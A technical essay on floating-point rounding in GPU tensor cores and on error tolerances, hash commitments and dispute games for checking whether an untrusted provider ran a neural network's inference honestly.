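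Low-precision arithmetic can produce very large errors. For example, if a program adds 4,096 ones in BF16, one at a time, the total stops growing at 256. The next BF16 number is 258, so 257 is a tie, which the tie-breaking rule rounds down to 256. Every later addition rounds the same way, so the final answer is 94% too low.

### BF16 inputs and FP32 sums

Kernels avoid this problem by keeping the running total in FP32. A BF16 number has 8 significant binary digits, so the product of two has at most 16, which fits easily into FP32's 24. The products are therefore exact unless they fall outside FP32's range. The kernel adds them in FP32 and rounds once to BF16 when it writes the result to memory. With $u_{16} = 2^{-8}$ for the final rounding and FP32's $\gamma_n$ for the additions, the bound is

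$$|\hat{y} - y| \le u_{16}|y| + (1+u_{16})\,\gamma_n \sum |x_i y_i|$$

The first part is proportional to the answer and the second to the total size of the terms, so the cancellation factor $\kappa = \sum |x_i y_i| / |y|$ determines which is larger. For length 4,096, $\gamma_n$ is about $2^{-12}$, and the two parts are equal when $\kappa = 2^{-8}/2^{-12} = 16$. With the probabilistic factor of $2^{-16}$ in place of $\gamma_n$, they are equal when $\kappa = 256$.

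| Cancellation factor $\kappa$ | Final rounding to BF16 | FP32 additions, worst case | FP32 additions, probabilistic ($\lambda = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.024% | 0.0015% |
| 16 | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.024% |
| 64 | 0.39% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 0.39% | 6.3% | 0.39% |
| 4,096 | 0.39% | 100% | 6.3% |

A sum of 4,096 terms with random signs typically has $\kappa$ around 64, which lies between the two crossovers. The additions make up about 80% of the worst-case tolerance for such a sum, but about 20% of the probabilistic one.

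Some kernels round more often than this. According to PyTorch's documentation, half-precision matrix products usually accumulate in single precision, but some GPUs, especially recent ones, allow a few truncations during accumulation. A kernel may also split a sum into segments and store each partial sum before combining them. If it stores them in BF16, the rounding error depends on the size of the partial sums rather than the size of the answer. With partial sums near 100 and −99, each can be off by 0.25, so the answer of 1 can be off by 0.5.

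### Why BF16 results agree exactly or differ by a whole step

Two honest GPUs that add in different orders get slightly different FP32 totals. Both totals usually round to the same BF16 number, but if the midpoint between two neighbouring BF16 numbers lies between the totals, one rounds up and the other rounds down.

For example, two totals a little above 1 might differ by 0.00001. The BF16 step there is 0.0078, so the chance that a rounding midpoint lies between them is about 1 in 780. If one does, rounding increases the difference to 0.0078. In a 4,096 by 4,096 tensor of such values, about 21,000 of the 16.8 million elements would differ by a full step and the rest would match exactly. Rounding leaves the average difference about the same but concentrates it in a few elements.

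Two FP32 totals that agree to five digits can still round to adjacent BF16 values, so a verifier who compares two BF16 tensors has to allow one full step of difference in every element. If the verifier leaves the reference unrounded, an honest BF16 value lies within half a step of it, plus the error from the additions. Half a step is still large compared with the difference in the totals, and it leaves a dishonest provider room to change results.

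### How a tensor core adds

Two groups worked out the unpublished rounding rules of NVIDIA's tensor cores by feeding them carefully chosen numbers and studying the output bits: Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, and Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. For 16-bit inputs and an FP32 total, they found that a tensor core takes a block of products and does the following:

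1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts every term to that exponent, keeps a fixed number of binary digits after the point and drops the rest.
4. It adds what remains as integers, so this addition is exact and the order within the block doesn't matter.
5. It converts the new total to FP32, again dropping any digits that don't fit.

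An A100 adds 8 products at a time and keeps 24 digits after the point. An H100 adds 16 and keeps 25.

Suppose an A100 adds 1 and seven products of $2^{-25}$. Each small product lies just below the last digit that the A100 keeps, so it drops all seven and returns 1. The exact sum is 1.75 FP32 steps above 1, which would become 1 plus two steps if rounded to nearest and 1 plus one step if rounded toward zero. Valpey et al. (2025) likewise found that this truncation matches none of the IEEE rounding modes. An H100 keeps the small products until the last stage and returns 1 plus one step, so honest runs on the two GPUs disagree even though software cannot choose the order of addition within the block.

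The result can even depend on which factors were multiplied to get a product. On a V100, which keeps 23 bits, Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25 and two products that each equal $2^{-23}$. They got $2.25 + 2^{-22}$ when 2.25 was computed as 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when it was computed as 1 × 2.25. The tensor core doesn't normalize products before adding them, so 1.5 × 1.5 has a lower exponent than 1 × 2.25, which leaves room for one more bit.

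Making an input larger can also make the sum smaller, as *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* showed in 2021. If an A100 adds eight products of $2^{-25}$ to a running total of $1 - 2^{-24}$, it keeps them all and returns $1 + 2^{-23}$. If the running total is exactly 1, its exponent is higher, so the A100 drops all eight products and returns 1. A verifier therefore can't find the range of possible outputs by running the GPU on the smallest and largest possible inputs.

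### A bound that allows for truncation

The standard model needs two changes here. First, it must allow for an error of almost a full step when digits are dropped, compared with at most half a step when rounding to nearest. Second, it must treat the block, rather than the single addition, as the unit of analysis. Khattak and Mikaitis call this unit a block fused multiply-add, following a rounding-error analysis of tensor cores by Blanchard and colleagues. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) derives deterministic and probabilistic bounds for tensor cores and tests them on random data.

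The measured rules lead to a simple worst-case bound. Let $F$ be the number of digits that the tensor core keeps after the point and $N$ the number of products in a block. Step 3 changes each term by less than $2^{-F}$ times the largest term. It leaves the term with the largest exponent intact, so at most $N$ terms lose anything. Step 5 changes the new total by less than $2^{-23}$ of its size. Dropping digits never makes a term larger, so the running total can't exceed $\sum |x_i y_i|$. A dot product of length $n$ takes $n/N$ blocks, and adding up their errors gives

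$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \left(n\,2^{-F} + \frac{n}{N}\,2^{-23}\right) \sum |x_i y_i|$$

For FP8 inputs on the L40S and H100, the last stage keeps only 13 digits, so $2^{-13}$ replaces $2^{-23}$.

| Inputs and GPU | Digits kept, $F$ | Products per block, $N$ | Bound for length 4,096, as a multiple of $\sum \lvert x_i y_i \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 on V100 | 23 | 4 | $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| FP16 or BF16 on A100 and L40S | 24 | 8 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
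| FP16 or BF16 on H100 and B200 | 25 | 16 | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| FP8 on L40S | 13 | 16 | 0.53 |
| FP8 on H100 | 13 | 32 | 0.52 |
| FP8 on B200 | 25 | 32 | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Standard FP32 bound, $\gamma_n$ | – | – | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The standard FP32 bound is safe for 16-bit inputs on an H100 or B200, but an A100 can exceed it. One product of 1, followed by groups of seven products just under $2^{-23}$ and one just under $2^{-24}$, produces an error of about $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$. Real activations are very unlikely to look like this, but a worst-case bound should still cover them.

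The formula assumes that no input is subnormal. Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores don't renormalize products of subnormal inputs. Such a product can therefore have a high exponent despite its small value, which makes other terms in the sum lose more digits than the formula allows. The formula also assumes that the kernel keeps any partial sums in FP32.

Truncation affects the probabilistic bound more, because that bound assumes errors with mean zero, and dropping digits always moves a positive number down. Suppose an A100 adds 4,096 positive FP16 products that average 1. By the end, the running total is in the thousands, so the last digit kept is worth $2^{-13}$ and each product loses about half of that. These losses and those from step 5 add up to an expected error of about $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ of the total. This is three times the probabilistic bound with $\lambda = 4$, and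 larger than the bounds meant to cover a whole tensor. A verifier who used those bounds on FP32 outputs would reject honest results.

In practice, a check on BF16 outputs would rarely detect this bias, because the final rounding to BF16 allows an error of 0.39%, which is about 85 times larger. The biases also largely cancel when the products have mixed signs, since positive and negative products lose digits in opposite directions. The bias is dangerous when a long run of positive terms builds up a large total that later terms cancel. The order of the blocks matters in such a sum because, as Cankaya points out, the running total determines which digits the next block keeps.

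### The L40S and A100 example

The four-term product for which Badash and colleagues report 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100 is

$$65504 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 0.001 \;-\; 65504 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 0.001$$

The result is 0 because truncation removes both small products and the large ones cancel. The number 65504 has exponent 15, so a GPU that keeps 24 digits drops anything smaller than $2^{15-24}$, or about 0.00195.

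But the A100 should also return 0. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two GPUs' tensor cores behave identically for FP16, and Badash and colleagues' own tests agree. The reported 0.0020 fits an H100 better. An H100 keeps one more digit, so it retains each small product as 0.00098 and returns a total of 0.00195. A kernel that added the two large products first would also give about 0.0020 on any GPU. The two runs did disagree, but the cause was probably the software or a mix-up of GPUs, not a difference between these two chips.

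A verifier that used an error bound would accept either answer. The absolute values of the terms add up to about 131,000, so even the standard FP32 bound allows an error of 0.03, which is 15 times the exact answer.

### AMD hardware and the limits of testing

On AMD's MI300X, Xie and colleagues found that FP16 and BF16 matrix instructions round the running total down, toward minus infinity, when they align it with the products. For example, $2048 \times 2048 - 2048 \times 2048 - 0.000001$ gave −0.25. With random inputs, the errors were biased negative. NVIDIA's errors are biased toward zero, so results from an honest AMD provider and an honest NVIDIA verifier can differ systematically as well as randomly. AMD's older MI250X replaces subnormal inputs with zero, so a bound for it needs an extra absolute term.

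All these rules come from experiments, which can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Xie and colleagues ran more than a million random tests per instruction and found no mismatches apart from the encoding of some NaNs, but 16 pairs of FP8 numbers allow about $10^{77}$ different inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis learned of one rule, a lower limit on the exponent used for alignment, only because a user reported a mismatch. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) found that one rounding step keeps 32 bits, not the 31 an earlier paper had reported, and traced the discrepancy to a second rounding step. A bound built on these rules may be wrong if the tests missed something. One missing bit could double an error term, so it seems wise to leave a margin of at least a factor of two.

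### Exponentials and reciprocals

Tensor cores only multiply and add, so GPUs use separate circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. *SFU-Sim* (Xie and Su, 2026) reconstructed how these circuits work on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. They use the leading digits of the input to pick a segment of the curve, look up three stored coefficients for that segment, and evaluate a quadratic in the remaining digits. Sine and cosine use 64 segments per quarter turn. The paper's model matched the hardware on every possible FP32 input.

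NVIDIA publishes only a maximum error for these functions. Two GPUs can both stay within that limit and return different bits, because they may store different coefficients or drop digits at different points. This is a problem for bit-exact verification, but an error bound requires only the maximum error. Replacing $u$ with the published or measured limit for each function fixes the bound.

The effect on the bound is small. Cankaya's measured deviation of two units in the last digit, plus the half unit that correct rounding already allows, comes to at most $5u$. Allowing $5u$ each for the exponential and the reciprocal raises the bound in the earlier softmax example from $301u$ to about $312u$. If the kernel stores the probabilities in BF16, that rounding alone can add an error of up to $65{,}536u$.

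The compiler may add a scaling step before the circuit or a correction after it, and these instructions can affect the error more than the circuit does. For example, the fast sine instruction first multiplies its input by a rounded value of $1/2\pi$ and drops the extra digits, so its absolute error grows with the size of the input. A verifier has to bound the error of the whole sequence of instructions that the kernel runs.

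### FP8 and 4-bit formats

For FP8, the GPU generation matters more than the format. The products are exact on every generation because E4M3 numbers have only 4 significant bits. But the L40S and H100 keep only 13 bits after the binary point when they add the products. PyTorch's *some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains the likely reason. The adders in a matrix multiplication unit need many more bits than the multipliers, so the cost of the circuit depends strongly on the precision of the sum.

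With 13 fraction bits, the worst-case error bound for a dot product of length 4,096 is about half the sum of the terms' absolute values. A provider could return 0 and pass whenever positive and negative terms cancel enough to make the true result smaller in magnitude than this bound, which they nearly always do in a neural network. Typical errors can be large too. If the products are all positive and average 1, the last bit kept near the end of the sum is worth 0.25, and the result is roughly 8% too low.

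According to Xie and colleagues, developers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that this noticeably hurt training accuracy on GPUs of the H100's generation. The developers addressed it by adding partial sums in full FP32 on the GPU's ordinary cores, which also tightens the bound. If a kernel moves its partial sum to an FP32 total after every 128 products, the tensor core handles only four blocks before each transfer, and the bound falls from 52% to 1.6% of $\sum |x_i y_i|$. This is still about a hundred times looser than the bound for BF16 inputs on the same GPU.

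The same H100 can also produce much more accurate FP8 products. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an older instruction converts FP8 inputs to FP16 and keeps 25 digits, while the newer instruction made for FP8 keeps 13. So a verifier needs to know which instruction was used, as well as the GPU and the number format. The B200 keeps 25 digits for FP8, and its FP8 bound is as tight as for BF16.

Four-bit formats look as if they should be worse, but their sums are the most accurate of all. A 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, so a block of numbers shares a scale factor. MXFP4 has one scale per 32 numbers, always a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one per 16 numbers, stored in 8 bits. On Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, Xie and colleagues found that the tensor core adds 16 products exactly, multiplies the sum by the scale factors exactly,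 and then combines four such groups with the running total, keeping 35 digits. Nearly all the error comes from the final conversion to FP32, which happens once per 64 products. For length 4,096, the worst-case bound is about

$$64 \times 2^{-23} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-6}$$

times the total size of the terms, or 20 times tighter than for BF16 inputs.

The difficulty in these formats is producing the inputs. Weights are the same for both sides because the provider quantizes them in advance, but activations have to be rounded during inference, and a tiny difference between two honest GPUs can move one across a rounding midpoint. The rounded results can then differ by as much as 12.5% of the value in E4M3 and 50% in a 4-bit format. If the largest number in an MXFP4 block is very close to a threshold, the scale factors can also differ by a factor of two, and all 32 numbers are then rounded on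 different grids. Song has the provider commit to the rounded numbers and their scales, so that both sides start the next matrix product from identical inputs. The rounding step still needs a tolerance wide enough for these differences.

### Writing the assumptions down

Song collects repairs like these in a "rounding contract", which states a maximum error for each operation and number format, using one of a few templates. The template for a split sum, for instance, accounts for the format of the stored partial sums. The provider commits to a contract in advance, along with the weights.

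A dishonest provider would prefer a loose contract, so Song sets a public limit on how loose it can be. After measuring real kernels, Song required FP32 for the partial sums of matrix products, which excludes the extra BF16 roundings described above. In tests of five models on a Blackwell GPU, the resulting tolerances rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix products and expert layers. These tests provide little evidence about FP8 on an H100, because Blackwell keeps 25 digits even for FP8. On an H100, an honest FP8 contract would have to be thousands of times looser unless the kernel moves its partial sums to FP32.

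Song expects hardware or kernel vendors to publish the contracts, and honest providers are guaranteed to pass only if the kernels meet them. NVIDIA already publishes error limits for its special functions. For tensor cores, a verifier currently has to get the numbers from reverse engineering.

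## Why bounds for a whole deep network become useless

The bounds described so far cover one operation and assume that the provider and the verifier run it on identical inputs. A verifier who has only the prompt and the model's final output needs a bound for the whole network. Each operation's bound then has to cover the errors already in its inputs as well as its own rounding errors, as with the steps inside softmax.

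### How a bound grows with depth

Let $D_\ell$ be a limit on how far the computed output of layer $\ell$ can lie from the exact output. The layer can enlarge the error it receives by a factor of at most $\alpha_\ell$, its sensitivity. Its own rounding adds a fresh error of at most $\beta_\ell$. This gives the recurrence

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell\,D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell, \qquad D_0 = 0$$

Murray proves a recurrence of this form for networks whose layers each multiply a vector by a matrix, add a bias and apply a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. In FP32, the sensitivity of such a layer is slightly more than the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The fresh error grows with the length of the incoming vector and with the number of terms in each sum.

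If every layer has the same sensitivity $\alpha$ and the same fresh error $\beta$, the bound after $L$ layers is

$$D_L = \beta\,\frac{\alpha^L - 1}{\alpha - 1}$$

or simply $L\beta$ when $\alpha = 1$. Take a model with 36 layers, the depth of the language model Qwen3-4B, and suppose that each layer has a sensitivity of 2 and a fresh error of $10^{-6}$. The bound is 1 millionth after one layer, 3 millionths after two and 7 millionths after three. It passes 1 at layer 20, and at the end it is

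$$10^{-6} \times (2^{36} - 1) \approx 6.9 \times 10^4$$

Logits are rarely larger than a few dozen, so a tolerance of 69,000 would accept any output at all.

A sensitivity of 2 is not extreme. A transformer block computes $x + f(x)$, adding its result to its own input, so an error in $x$ reaches the output by two routes. Even if $f$ never enlarges an error, the worst-case sensitivity of the sum is $1 + 1 = 2$. The final bound depends heavily on this number:

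| Sensitivity of each layer | Bound after 12 layers | After 24 layers | After 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000012 | 0.000024 | 0.000036 |
| 1.1 | 0.000021 | 0.000088 | 0.0003 |
| 1.5 | 0.00026 | 0.034 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 17 | 69,000 |

Slightly loose estimates of each layer's sensitivity therefore make the bound for a deep network far too large. Murray found that the standard quick formulas for the spectral norm gave values 4 to 16 times too high for each hidden layer. Multiplied over all the layers of a network, these errors made the estimate too high by a factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$.

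More accurate arithmetic is only of limited help. At a sensitivity of 2, halving the fresh error allows one more layer before the bound reaches a given size. BF16 has a unit roundoff 65,536 times that of FP32, so if the fresh error grew in proportion, the bound would reach any given size 16 layers earlier. FP64 would bring the final bound in the example down to about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$, but providers don't serve language models in FP64.

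The example also understates the bound's growth by keeping the fresh error constant. In Murray's bound, the fresh error is proportional to a limit on the length of the incoming vector, and the sensitivities multiply that limit too. If the fresh error also doubles at every layer, the bound after $L$ layers becomes $L\,2^{L-1}\beta$, or about 1.2 million for the 36-layer model. Yao and colleagues don't pass bounds from one operation to the next because they consider this impractical for deep models.

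These bounds assume that small errors have limited effects. That assumption fails when a model picks its next token or sends a token to one of several expert subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change the choice.

### Why real errors grow much less

The recurrence assumes that the error reaching each layer points in the direction that layer stretches most, but real errors don't do this at every layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a sensitivity of 2, so the recurrence multiplies an incoming error by 4, even though the two layers together leave every vector unchanged. Eighteen such pairs would have a combined sensitivity of 1, but the recurrence gives a bound of $2^{36}$.

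Typical errors also grow less than the worst ones within a single layer. A large square matrix of independent random numbers stretches a typical vector about half as much as the vector it stretches most, so a layer with a worst-case sensitivity of 2 would leave the length of a typical error roughly unchanged. If the new errors introduced by each layer have random signs, 36 of them add up to about $\sqrt{36} = 6$ times one of them, as with the rounding errors in a sum. On these assumptions, the error after 36 layers is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$, ten orders of magnitude below the bound. This estimate is rough because trained weights aren't random, but it suggests that most of the bound comes from repeated worst-case assumptions.

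Normalization also helps. Most language models divide each hidden vector by its root-mean-square size before passing it to the next block. This nearly removes any error that only made the vector longer or shorter. It also keeps the numbers entering each block at a similar scale, so new errors needn't grow with depth. Other errors are divided by the same number as the vector, so they stay the same size relative to it, and their absolute size grows when the vector is very short. A worst-case bound has to allow for short vectors, so it can't assume normalization will help.

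### A tolerance for a single layer

A verifier could avoid most of this growth by checking one layer at a time. However, a single transformer layer contains several matrix products in a row, and Song found that a bound carried through only two of them is already too loose to be useful.

The feed-forward half of a layer multiplies its input by one set of weights, applies an elementwise function, and multiplies the result by another set. The verifier must replace every weight with its absolute value to carry an error limit for each element through a matrix product, because the errors could have any signs. If 1,024 inputs have independent errors of similar size, and the weights are similar in size too, the resulting limit is about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ times the typical error in the output. Song estimates from a model with random weights that the limit at the end of a layer is tens of times the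 true error.

Song then measured the tolerance on two small language models running in BF16. This check used spectral norms instead of separate limits for each element. The verifier could see the hidden states between layers and the current token's keys and values (the vectors that attention uses), but nothing else inside a layer. The median tolerances, as multiples of what the computation adds to the hidden state, were:

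| Part of the layer | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward half | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Attention half | $7.3 \times 10^{38}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Whole layer | $7.2 \times 10^{87}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{48}$ |

A provider that skips the computation and adds nothing makes an error of exactly 1 on this scale. With any tolerance above 1, that provider passes, so the check is useless even for the feed-forward half.

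The huge error bounds for attention probably come from its exponentials. If the error in a score is bounded by 90, the corresponding exponential can be off by a factor of up to $e^{90}$, or about $10^{39}$. Real attention outputs can't have errors nearly this large, because they are weighted averages of the value vectors. A better formula could cap the tolerance at the spread of those vectors, but it would still accept a provider that averaged them with entirely the wrong weights.

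In principle, a layer-level tolerance could be much tighter. Song calculated an idealized one from the layer's derivatives at the actual input, which capture how the directions of errors line up from one step to the next. This tolerance was 0.067 times what the layer adds for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.047 times for Llama. But it ignores higher-order terms, and it requires new spectral norms for every input, which would take too much computation inside a cryptographic proof.

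Even a fairly tight check at this level can miss cheating. Song ran several cheats on Qwen3-0.6B and recorded the share of the model's computing cost that each check flagged:

| Cheat | Check on each matrix product | Check on each layer |
|---|---|---|
| A different, smaller model | 82.4% | 100% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 68.1% | 75.9% |
| Weights and activations rounded to FP8 | 68.1% | 38.3% |
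| Only weights rounded to FP8 | 68.1% | 3.3% |
| Attention limited to 16 tokens | 7.8% | 0% |

The layer check flagged some cheats, so it can't have used the enormous tolerances in the previous table. Its tolerances were presumably closer to those of the idealized version. The check works well against crude substitutions but almost never detects a model whose weights are rounded to FP8, which is a much more tempting way to save money. The test used only six prompts and simulated the FP8 rounding, so the percentages may differ in a real deployment.

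### How far honest runs drift apart

Two studies measured how differences between honest runs develop through a network, and their results seem at first to conflict. Yao and colleagues compared operations in BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and the image classifier ResNet-152 across different GPU models in FP32. The average difference was typically between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, with occasional spikes, and did not increase systematically with depth. Cankaya found that the 1 to 5% differences in hidden states between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 accumulated through the layers.

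Precision could explain most of the contrast. Cankaya doesn't state the number format for this comparison, but the paper's other tests used BF16 or smaller formats. Rounding to BF16 can change a number by at most about 0.4%. Suppose that each of the 28 layers in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model used here, adds a difference of 0.4% of the hidden state's length. The total would be about 2% if these differences were independent, and 11% if they all pointed the same way. A measured range of 1 to 5% is therefore unsurprising for BF16. FP32's unit roundoff is 65,536 times smaller, and if every difference shrank by that factor, the independent total would be about $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

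The set-ups differed in other ways too. Yao and colleagues used PyTorch's determinism settings and varied the GPU, while Cankaya kept the GPU model fixed and changed to a library version that selected different kernels. Cankaya measured the distance between whole vectors relative to their length, whereas Yao and colleagues plotted an average over the elements of each tensor, which can hide a few large errors.

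Yao and colleagues describe running the whole model on each GPU and then comparing the outputs of each operation, so the differences should include errors inherited from earlier layers. If they instead gave each operation identical inputs, that would also explain the flat curve, because no errors would carry over from earlier layers. Even with inherited errors, a gradual sixfold rise like the one in the random-error estimate might be hard to see among the spikes on a logarithmic plot. Running one model in both FP32 and BF16 on the same pairs of set-ups would show how much precision matters, but neither study did this.

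Both results are still far below the worst case. With a fresh error of 0.4% and a sensitivity of 2, the recurrence would allow a difference of about a million times the hidden state's length after 28 layers. The largest difference Cankaya reported was 5%.

### Whole-network guarantees that work

Bounds for entire networks can be useful when the networks are small and insensitive. Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove that a classifier will give the same label to every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given one. Most of their tools assume exact arithmetic, but Murray adds the rounding error to the proof. Let $\hat{m}$ be the computed gap between the top score and another class's score, and let $K$ be the most that this gap can change per unit of distance in exact arithmetic. The label is safe if, for every other class,

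$$\hat{m} > K\varepsilon + E_{\text{here}} + E_{\text{nearby}}$$

where the two $E$ terms bound the rounding error in the gap, at the given input and at any input within $\varepsilon$ of it. Both come from the layer recurrence.

Murray tested this on networks with 5 to 12 hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons, trained with a method that keeps their sensitivity low. The table shows the share of test inputs for which the method could prove that the label was safe:

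| Task | Exact arithmetic | FP32, worst-case bound | FP32, with help from an FP64 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

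In most cases, allowing for rounding causes only a small loss. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are much larger relative to $\varepsilon$, so rounding errors use up more of the available gap. The network architecture doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same one. The loss also increases with network width. On HIGGS, it rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points as the hidden layers grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons. In FP16, the method couldn't certify any inputs.

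How a tool tracks rounding also makes a big difference. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, an existing verifier that adds a rounding allowance to every product. On the 47-class EMNIST task, the share of inputs that GPUPoly could both certify and classify correctly fell from 54.5% in exact arithmetic to 0.7% in FP32. With help from an FP64 run, the share for Murray's method fell only from 71.3% to 70.1%. The comparison favored GPUPoly by leaving out some of the FP32 rounding.

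The FP64 run helps because its own worst-case error is tiny. Write $\hat{z}$ for the FP32 hidden state, $z$ for the exact one and $\hat{z}_{64}$ for the one from the FP64 run. Then

$$\|\hat{z} - z\| \le \|\hat{z} - \hat{z}_{64}\| + D_{64}$$

where $D_{64}$ is the FP64 run's bound. A verifier could apply the same inequality to a provider's hidden state and learn almost exactly how far it lies from the true one. This still wouldn't provide a tolerance. It measures the error in the provider's answer but sets no limit on the error that an honest GPU could have made.

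A certificate with $\varepsilon = 0$ would be more directly useful, since it guarantees that every machine covered by the assumptions returns the same label for that input. A provider that returned a different label must have computed something else. But a cheaper model will often return the certified label too, and checking the label would not detect the substitution in those cases.

Murray's proof also doesn't yet cover language models. It excludes activation functions that round, residual connections (the $x + f(x)$ step), normalization layers that run as separate steps, and fused or reduced-precision kernels. Transformers on tensor cores use nearly all of these. Murray expects each missing kind of layer to add only one more term to the bound, but extra terms wouldn't tighten a bound for a deep BF16 model.

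### Guarantees for the deployed network

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the floating-point output the network produces when it runs. In the earlier FP16 example of adding 65504, −65504 and 1, a verifier that adds the numbers in this order gets an interval containing only 1, but a GPU that uses another order can return 0.

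Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on image classifiers they had designed to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of addition. None of the set-ups detected this in every case, and all ten missed the classifier whose behaviour depended on precision. Because these networks were deliberately malicious, the result doesn't mean that ordinary models often violate their bounds. It is still relevant to untrusted GPUs because a dishonest provider might also have designed the model.

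A bound based on $\gamma_n$, like Murray's, holds for any order of addition, but it is looser and still assumes a known precision and rounding to nearest, which tensor cores don't use. Szász and colleagues note that interval methods would also be reliable if they followed the deployed network's exact order, precision and rounding rules. But a verifier who knew all of these would hardly need a bound, because Cankaya used essentially the same information to predict the GPU's output bit for bit.

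## Checking one operation at a time from committed inputs

A verifier can avoid this growth by starting each check from the provider's intermediate values. If the provider supplies the input and output tensors of a matrix multiplication, the verifier can multiply the same input by the same weights and compare the results. Both computations then start with the same errors from earlier layers, so $D_{\ell-1}$ is 0 in the recurrence $D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell$, and the verifier has to tolerate only the operation's own rounding error $\beta_\ell$. In the 36-layer example, the tolerance falls from 69,000 to one millionth.

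### Fixing the inputs with hashes

This works only if the provider can't change the tensors after learning which operation the verifier will check. The provider therefore commits to them in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one. SHA-256, for example, turns data of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs that give the same hash, so the provider can't later reveal a different tensor that matches the published hash.

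A Merkle tree extends this to many tensors. The provider hashes each tensor, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. To show that one tensor belongs to the tree, the provider reveals it with one neighbouring hash per level, or 12 hashes for a tree of 4,096 tensors.

The commitments must also link the operations to each other. Otherwise a provider could show a correct output for one operation and feed something else into the next. In FlashProve-Next, Song gives every tensor one address in the tree, which the operation that produces the tensor and every operation that uses it must read.

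### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A verifier who disagrees with the final output has to find the operation that caused the disagreement. Earlier protocols did this with a dispute game, in which the two sides repeatedly narrow down where their computations diverge. In *Agatha* (2021), the verifier follows Merkle paths to the first value on which the two sides differ, and the game ends at one basic operation, such as an addition. In *opML* (2024), the two sides first narrow the dispute to one node of the computation graph, which they can do at full speed on GPUs. They then translate that node into virtual machine instructions and search those.

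These games look for values that differ at all, so honest rounding differences between GPUs would set them off. TAO, the protocol of Yao and colleagues, keeps the game but replaces equality with tolerances. It works as follows:

1. The model's owner writes the model as a graph of operations and publishes one Merkle root for the weights and another for the graph. The owner also commits to a measured threshold for each operation, based on differences between honest runs on several GPUs.
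2. The provider runs the model on its own hardware and posts a hash that covers both roots, the client's input, the output, and details such as the device type, kernel versions and number formats.
3. Verifiers have a fixed period in which to object. If nobody does, the result becomes final and the provider gets paid.
4. A verifier who reruns the model and finds a difference above the threshold can open a dispute. The provider splits the graph into consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each one.
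5. The verifier picks the first slice whose outputs differ by more than the thresholds allow. This choice also accepts all earlier slices, and with them the inputs of the chosen one. The provider splits that slice again, and the two sides continue until a single operation is left.
6. A final check on that operation decides who loses a deposit.

A coordinator records the commitments, enforces deadlines and holds the deposits. The prototype used a smart contract on an Ethereum test network, but a trusted central server could do the same job.

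A graph of 2,048 operations takes 11 rounds if the provider splits it in half each time. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, so the method is practical for large models.

The search is less reliable with tolerances than with exact equality. When results must match exactly, if the two sides agree on a slice's inputs but not its outputs, at least one operation inside must differ. With tolerances, ten operations could each stay just within their limits while their combined differences exceed the limit at the end of the slice. The search would then end at an operation that passes its check, and the verifier would lose its deposit over a complaint that was justified when the dispute began. Yao and colleagues don't prove that this can't happen. They rely on measurements in which differences between honest runs stayed roughly flat through the network, and on tests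 of attacks designed to make small deviations accumulate.

### The final check

Once the dispute reaches a single operation, both sides have agreed on its inputs, and the verifier recomputes it. If any element of the provider's output differs from the verifier's result by more than the theoretical bound, the verifier demands a proof that a standard FP32 execution would put the output within the bound. The coordinator checks the proof, and the provider loses the dispute if it can't supply a valid one.

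If every element lies within the bound, the dispute goes to a committee. Each member reruns the operation on the committed inputs, compares the result with the measured thresholds, and votes. Members rerun only one operation, so they need much less computing power than the provider.

The measured thresholds for transformers are far tighter than the theoretical bounds, and the committee votes on any output whose error falls between the two. An honest majority will reject an output whose error is 50 times the threshold, but a corrupt majority could let it pass. A provider whose error exceeds the theoretical bound loses without a vote, even if the whole committee is corrupt.

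### What a dispute costs

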